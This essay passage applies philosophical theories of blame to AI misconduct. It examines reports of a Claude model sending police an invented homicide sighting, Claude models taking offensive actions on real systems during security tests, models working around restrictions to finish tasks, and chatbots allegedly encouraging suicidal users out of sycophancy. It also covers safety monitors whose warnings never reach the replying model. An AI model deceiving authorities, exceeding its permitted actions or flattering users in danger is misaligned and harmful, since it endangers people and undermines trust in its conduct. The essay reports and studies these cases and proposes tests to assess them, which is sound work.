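Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a real, unsolved murder. It wrote as someone who might have seen the killer, but it had invented the sighting. Families have also sued OpenAI over conversations that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had with people who later died by suicide.

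If these systems can care about people, then to judge them as Arpaly judges people, we would need to know what each system registered about the people affected and whether it judged that its conduct was permissible. We would also need to know whether that judgment made any difference, and what the system would have done if it had cared more.

### An invented witness

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on unintended things its models had done on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the passages about the tip. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive,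 but didn't rule out submitting forms.

One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page gave no description of a suspect. It added a street name from the page and a request for the police to get in touch, then submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the email went to a spam folder and that nobody at the department knew about the tip until Anthropic reported it 81 days later. Anthropic says that this case and others like it had minimal real-world impact. But the model deserves no credit for the email being filtered as spam. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on a sighting that never happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits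 a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

### Did the model think anyone would read the tip?

The model picked out the street and wrote what a witness might write, so it had apparently worked out that the page was about a killing and that the form was for people who knew something. But it could have understood this without believing that the killing was real, as an actor in a crime drama does. If the model thought the form was only a prop, its mistake was factual, like Anne's.

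Some evidence suggests that the model took the site to be real. The page was on the live internet, and there is little reason to forbid a model to buy things or open accounts on websites that don't work. Other evidence suggests that it didn't. The phrase "example tasks" suggests an exercise, and the line about a description that the page never gave sounds like a stock witness statement. The model also asked the police to contact it but left no contact details. This may not show what it believed, because Anthropic had forbidden it to enter personal data.

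The Anthropic statements quoted by Bot Mutiny, Novaknown and Fortune don't settle the matter. Anthropic could point to a specific false belief in a related test, where it had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The accounts of the tip mention no comparable factual error.

Anthropic's interpretation is that Claude had "only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis may change this view. This interpretation concerns what Claude was trying to do, which is different from what it believed. Suppose Priya is learning to run a hospital switchboard, and her supervisor tells her to practise. She calls the fire brigade and reports a made-up fire. If she thinks the line is disconnected, she has made an honest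 mistake. If she knows it is live, she may still be only practising, with no wish to mislead anyone, but she hasn't given enough thought to the firefighters or to people whose houses are really on fire.

So even if Anthropic is right about the model's purpose, which would rule out ill will, the model may still have lacked good will. The concern view would excuse the model if it believed that nobody would receive the tip, but not if it knew that the police would. If it only suspected that they might, it resembles Alice, who thought there was an even chance that the powder was cyanide, and Harman would blame it for going ahead.

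### What more concern would have changed

The model may have judged the tip permissible, perhaps because its instructions banned only "destructive" submissions. Or it may never have considered whether the tip was permissible. If it did, it may have concluded only that the rules allowed the tip, which needn't involve any moral judgment.

If the model did make a moral judgment, and would have left the form alone had it thought the tip wrong, Rosen might excuse it. Harman would not excuse it if it knew that it was giving the police a false sighting. Miller's excuse covers agents who care enough about the people affected but overvalue something else that matters. The only thing this model could plausibly have overvalued is finishing an exercise.

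Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This doesn't fit the tip very well, since nothing was stopping the model from completing its task. The model also chose the task, and could have looked up the date of the murder or filled in the form without submitting it. If the model knew the form was live, even a little concern would have been enough for it to pick another exercise, so on Arpaly's measure the tip would show a serious lack of concern.

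Anthropic has tried one way of checking whether a false belief explains what a model did. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so they seem to have Anne's excuse. Researchers then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

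Mythos 5 may still have had an excuse to begin with. Suppose Anne would have poisoned Bill even if she had known what the powder was. That would be a terrible fact about her, but her lack of concern for Bill doesn't explain what she did. She was only trying to sweeten his coffee when she stirred the powder in, and she would have done the same if she had cared about him more.

Ingram's *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, which applies Arpaly's theory to criminal negligence, assumes that we blame people for what they do and not for their characters. If this is right, the edited transcript is evidence of how little Mythos 5 cared about the organisations it might harm, but whether it was to blame for the original break-in still depends on what it believed at the time. If it already suspected that the systems were real, it was in Alice's position.

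Anthropic could rerun the July task in a similar way. It could tell Haiku 4.5 in some runs that every site is live and that people read what it submits, and in others that the sites are copies that send nothing. Anthropic normally runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, according to Park's Korean summary of the report (2026), so it could compare how often Haiku sends invented tips in each case instead of relying on one night. If Haiku sent them only to the copies, it probably wouldn't knowingly mislead detectives.

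The most useful record, though, would be any reasoning the model wrote on July 18 before it submitted the form. If it wrote none, researchers could replay the transcript and search the model's internal states for a representation of a person receiving the tip.

The police have a complaint against Anthropic either way. They said in a statement that technology companies must take the steps needed to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic sent a model to random live websites without telling it not to submit forms. To judge whether that showed too little concern, we have to look at the people who designed the test.

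### The ChatGPT lawsuits

The lawsuits against OpenAI make several kinds of allegation. A Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a claim that the chatbot didn't do enough to prevent a death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports an allegation that the chatbot's design led to a daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

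The defendants are OpenAI and, in the Canadian mother's case, its chief executive, so the courts don't have to decide whether ChatGPT cared about anyone. A claim about design or negligence is about what the company did, and it could succeed even if the model were unable to care. The allegations of encouragement and of not doing enough are also about the chatbot's behavior, so we can ask what they would show about the model if true.

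A model might encourage a user without ill will, going along with nearly anything the user says because its training rewarded answers that people liked. On Arpaly's account, a model that recognised the danger and agreed anyway, because agreement pleases people, would be morally indifferent. It would be like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only for the sake of trade and would cheat if dishonesty became good for business.

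It also matters how the model understood the user. If a user states plainly that she is in danger, the model receives her words but may take them for song lyrics or part of a story she is writing. That factual mistake could excuse the model only if it had no real suspicion that she meant what she wrote. A model that suspected she did could easily have asked her, so one that carried on without asking would resemble Alice.

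The model might also have recognised the danger and judged its replies permissible. Continuing to talk to someone in danger may well be permissible, and even right, since ending the conversation could leave her more alone. A model that kept talking to her and urged her to contact someone who could help might show more concern than one that ended the conversation. So the length of a conversation is little evidence of wrongdoing. If the model did something wrong, it was in what it said or failed to say.

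Perhaps it didn't challenge her because it thought it should respect her wishes. Respect for people's wishes is a genuine moral consideration, so Miller's excuse is most plausible here. But he suggests that the excuse applies only if the overvalued consideration isn't vastly less important than the one it displaced, and that is hard to claim when someone's life is in danger.

We might also doubt that respect was the real motive. Researchers could check whether the model respects wishes that make a conversation less pleasant, such as a user's request for harsh criticism of her novel. If it respects only the wish for agreement, it probably values approval. To find out whether the model was morally ignorant, researchers could also ask a separate copy whether the replies were permissible. If the copy said the replies were wrong, even Rosen would have less reason to excuse the model.

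### When one program detects the danger and another replies

A chatbot may consist of several programs. Suppose a monitoring program scores every message for signs that the user is in danger, while a separate language model writes the replies. The monitor gives one message a very high score and stores the score in a log. The language model never receives the score, and its next reply is cheerful and useless. There may be no single program in the chatbot that knew about the danger and carried on regardless, even though it would be natural to say that the chatbot did.

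Suppose Hannah and Omar work for a county. Hannah knows that a bridge can't carry more than ten tonnes, and Omar knows that a thirty-tonne lorry will cross it this afternoon. If they never speak, neither of them knows that the lorry will fall into the river. We can't combine what they know and blame either of them as though one person had known it all, but we may want to know who arranged for them not to speak.

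Unlike Hannah and Omar, the monitor and the language model process the same message. The monitor's score therefore shows that a program could detect the danger from those words, but not that the language model detected it. The model may still have recognised the danger from the message alone, in which case it doesn't matter that it never received the score.

If we treat the whole chatbot as the agent, it had all the information, but it must also have desires for its failure to respond to show that it lacked a better one. It isn't obvious that a model, a monitor and a log together have any. The people who run them do, and we can reasonably ask what they wanted the scores for. If they used the scores to count incidents for a quarterly report but never to change a reply or alert anyone, that is evidence about their concern for users, but not about the model's.

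We would need the exact text the language model processed before it replied to know what information it had. That text might include the monitor's warning or notes from the user's earlier conversations. A user may reasonably expect a chatbot to remember something they confided a few days earlier, but a model can't have ignored a conversation it never received.

### Danger in view but not attended to

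A model might also have all the information it needs and still fail to notice that someone is in danger. It would never consider the possibility of danger, so it wouldn't have a belief that she is safe in the way that Anne has a belief that the powder is sugar. The model in Philadelphia may have failed in this way too, by writing its tip without representing anybody who might read it.

Legal theorists have the same problem with criminal negligence, in which a person causes harm through a risk she didn't notice. Ingram reports that Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think such a person isn't culpable because "culpability entails control". A driver controls her decision to drive, but not the risk from a tyre fault she doesn't know about. Antony Duff replies that failing to notice a risk can itself express indifference to other people. Ingram sides with Duff and uses Arpaly's theory to explain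 what this indifference is. He thinks the theory suits negligence because it doesn't make blame depend on any special act of choice or self-control. It may suit language models for the same reason, since it is controversial whether they choose anything.

Not every lapse expresses indifference. Ingram recalls Arpaly's example of Jane, who breaks a promise to return a book within a month because she has major depression. Her illness keeps her from acting on the concern she has. A very long conversation might affect a model similarly. If the model responds well to a sign of danger in the tenth message but misses the same sign in the thousandth, the length of the conversation may be keeping it from acting on a concern it has.

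Looking at what else an agent notices can help distinguish the two. A friend who forgets the date of your operation may just be bad with dates, but if he always remembers when concert tickets go on sale, you may wonder how much he cares about you. Researchers could run a similar test by putting equally subtle remarks into long conversations, some suggesting that the user is in danger and others that her deadline has moved to Tuesday. If a model misses both, it probably has trouble with long texts, but if it notices only the deadline, that is some evidence that the danger matters less to it.

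But the model may only lack practice. Its training may have included thousands of deadlines and very few people in danger, and Rudy-Hiller's point that noticing moral reasons is a skill could apply here. So the researchers should also ask a separate copy of the model whether the user is in danger. If the copy can't tell, the model lacks the skill, and if it answers correctly, the model had the skill and didn't use it. Even a correct answer wouldn't prove that the model was indifferent, because the question directs the copy's attention to the danger.

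Other theorists trace blame for inattention to an earlier fault. In a case that Ingram discusses, a climber's rope snaps and her friend falls to his death. She wasn't thinking about the weakness in the rope, but if she noticed it the week before, she is to blame for leaving the rope in her bag. This approach fits a company better than a model. A company resembles the climber if it finds that its model misses signs of danger in long conversations and releases it anyway. The model usually made no such earlier decision, so it is likely to be blameworthy for not noticing only on an account like Ingram's.

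If the allegations about harmful replies are true, the verdict on the model that wrote them depends on its state at the time:

| State of the model that replied | Verdict if blame depends on concern | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Took the user's words for fiction, without suspecting otherwise | Excused | Any reasoning it wrote before replying |
| Suspected danger and didn't ask | Blameworthy | The same reasoning, and its replies when the danger is explicit |
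| Recognised the danger and judged its replies permissible | Blameworthy for Harman and Arpaly, and probably for Miller | A separate copy's judgment of the replies |
| Never received the warning, and couldn't have inferred the danger | Excused | The exact text it processed |
| Could have noticed the danger and didn't | Blameworthy if the lapse came from lack of concern | Tests with equally faint remarks about other things |

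OpenAI would have to run these tests on the version of the model that wrote the replies. A company can change a model's training in response to a death, and the new version might then pass every test. That would be good for the people who use it, but a family still wouldn't learn from those results what the earlier version had registered about their daughter.
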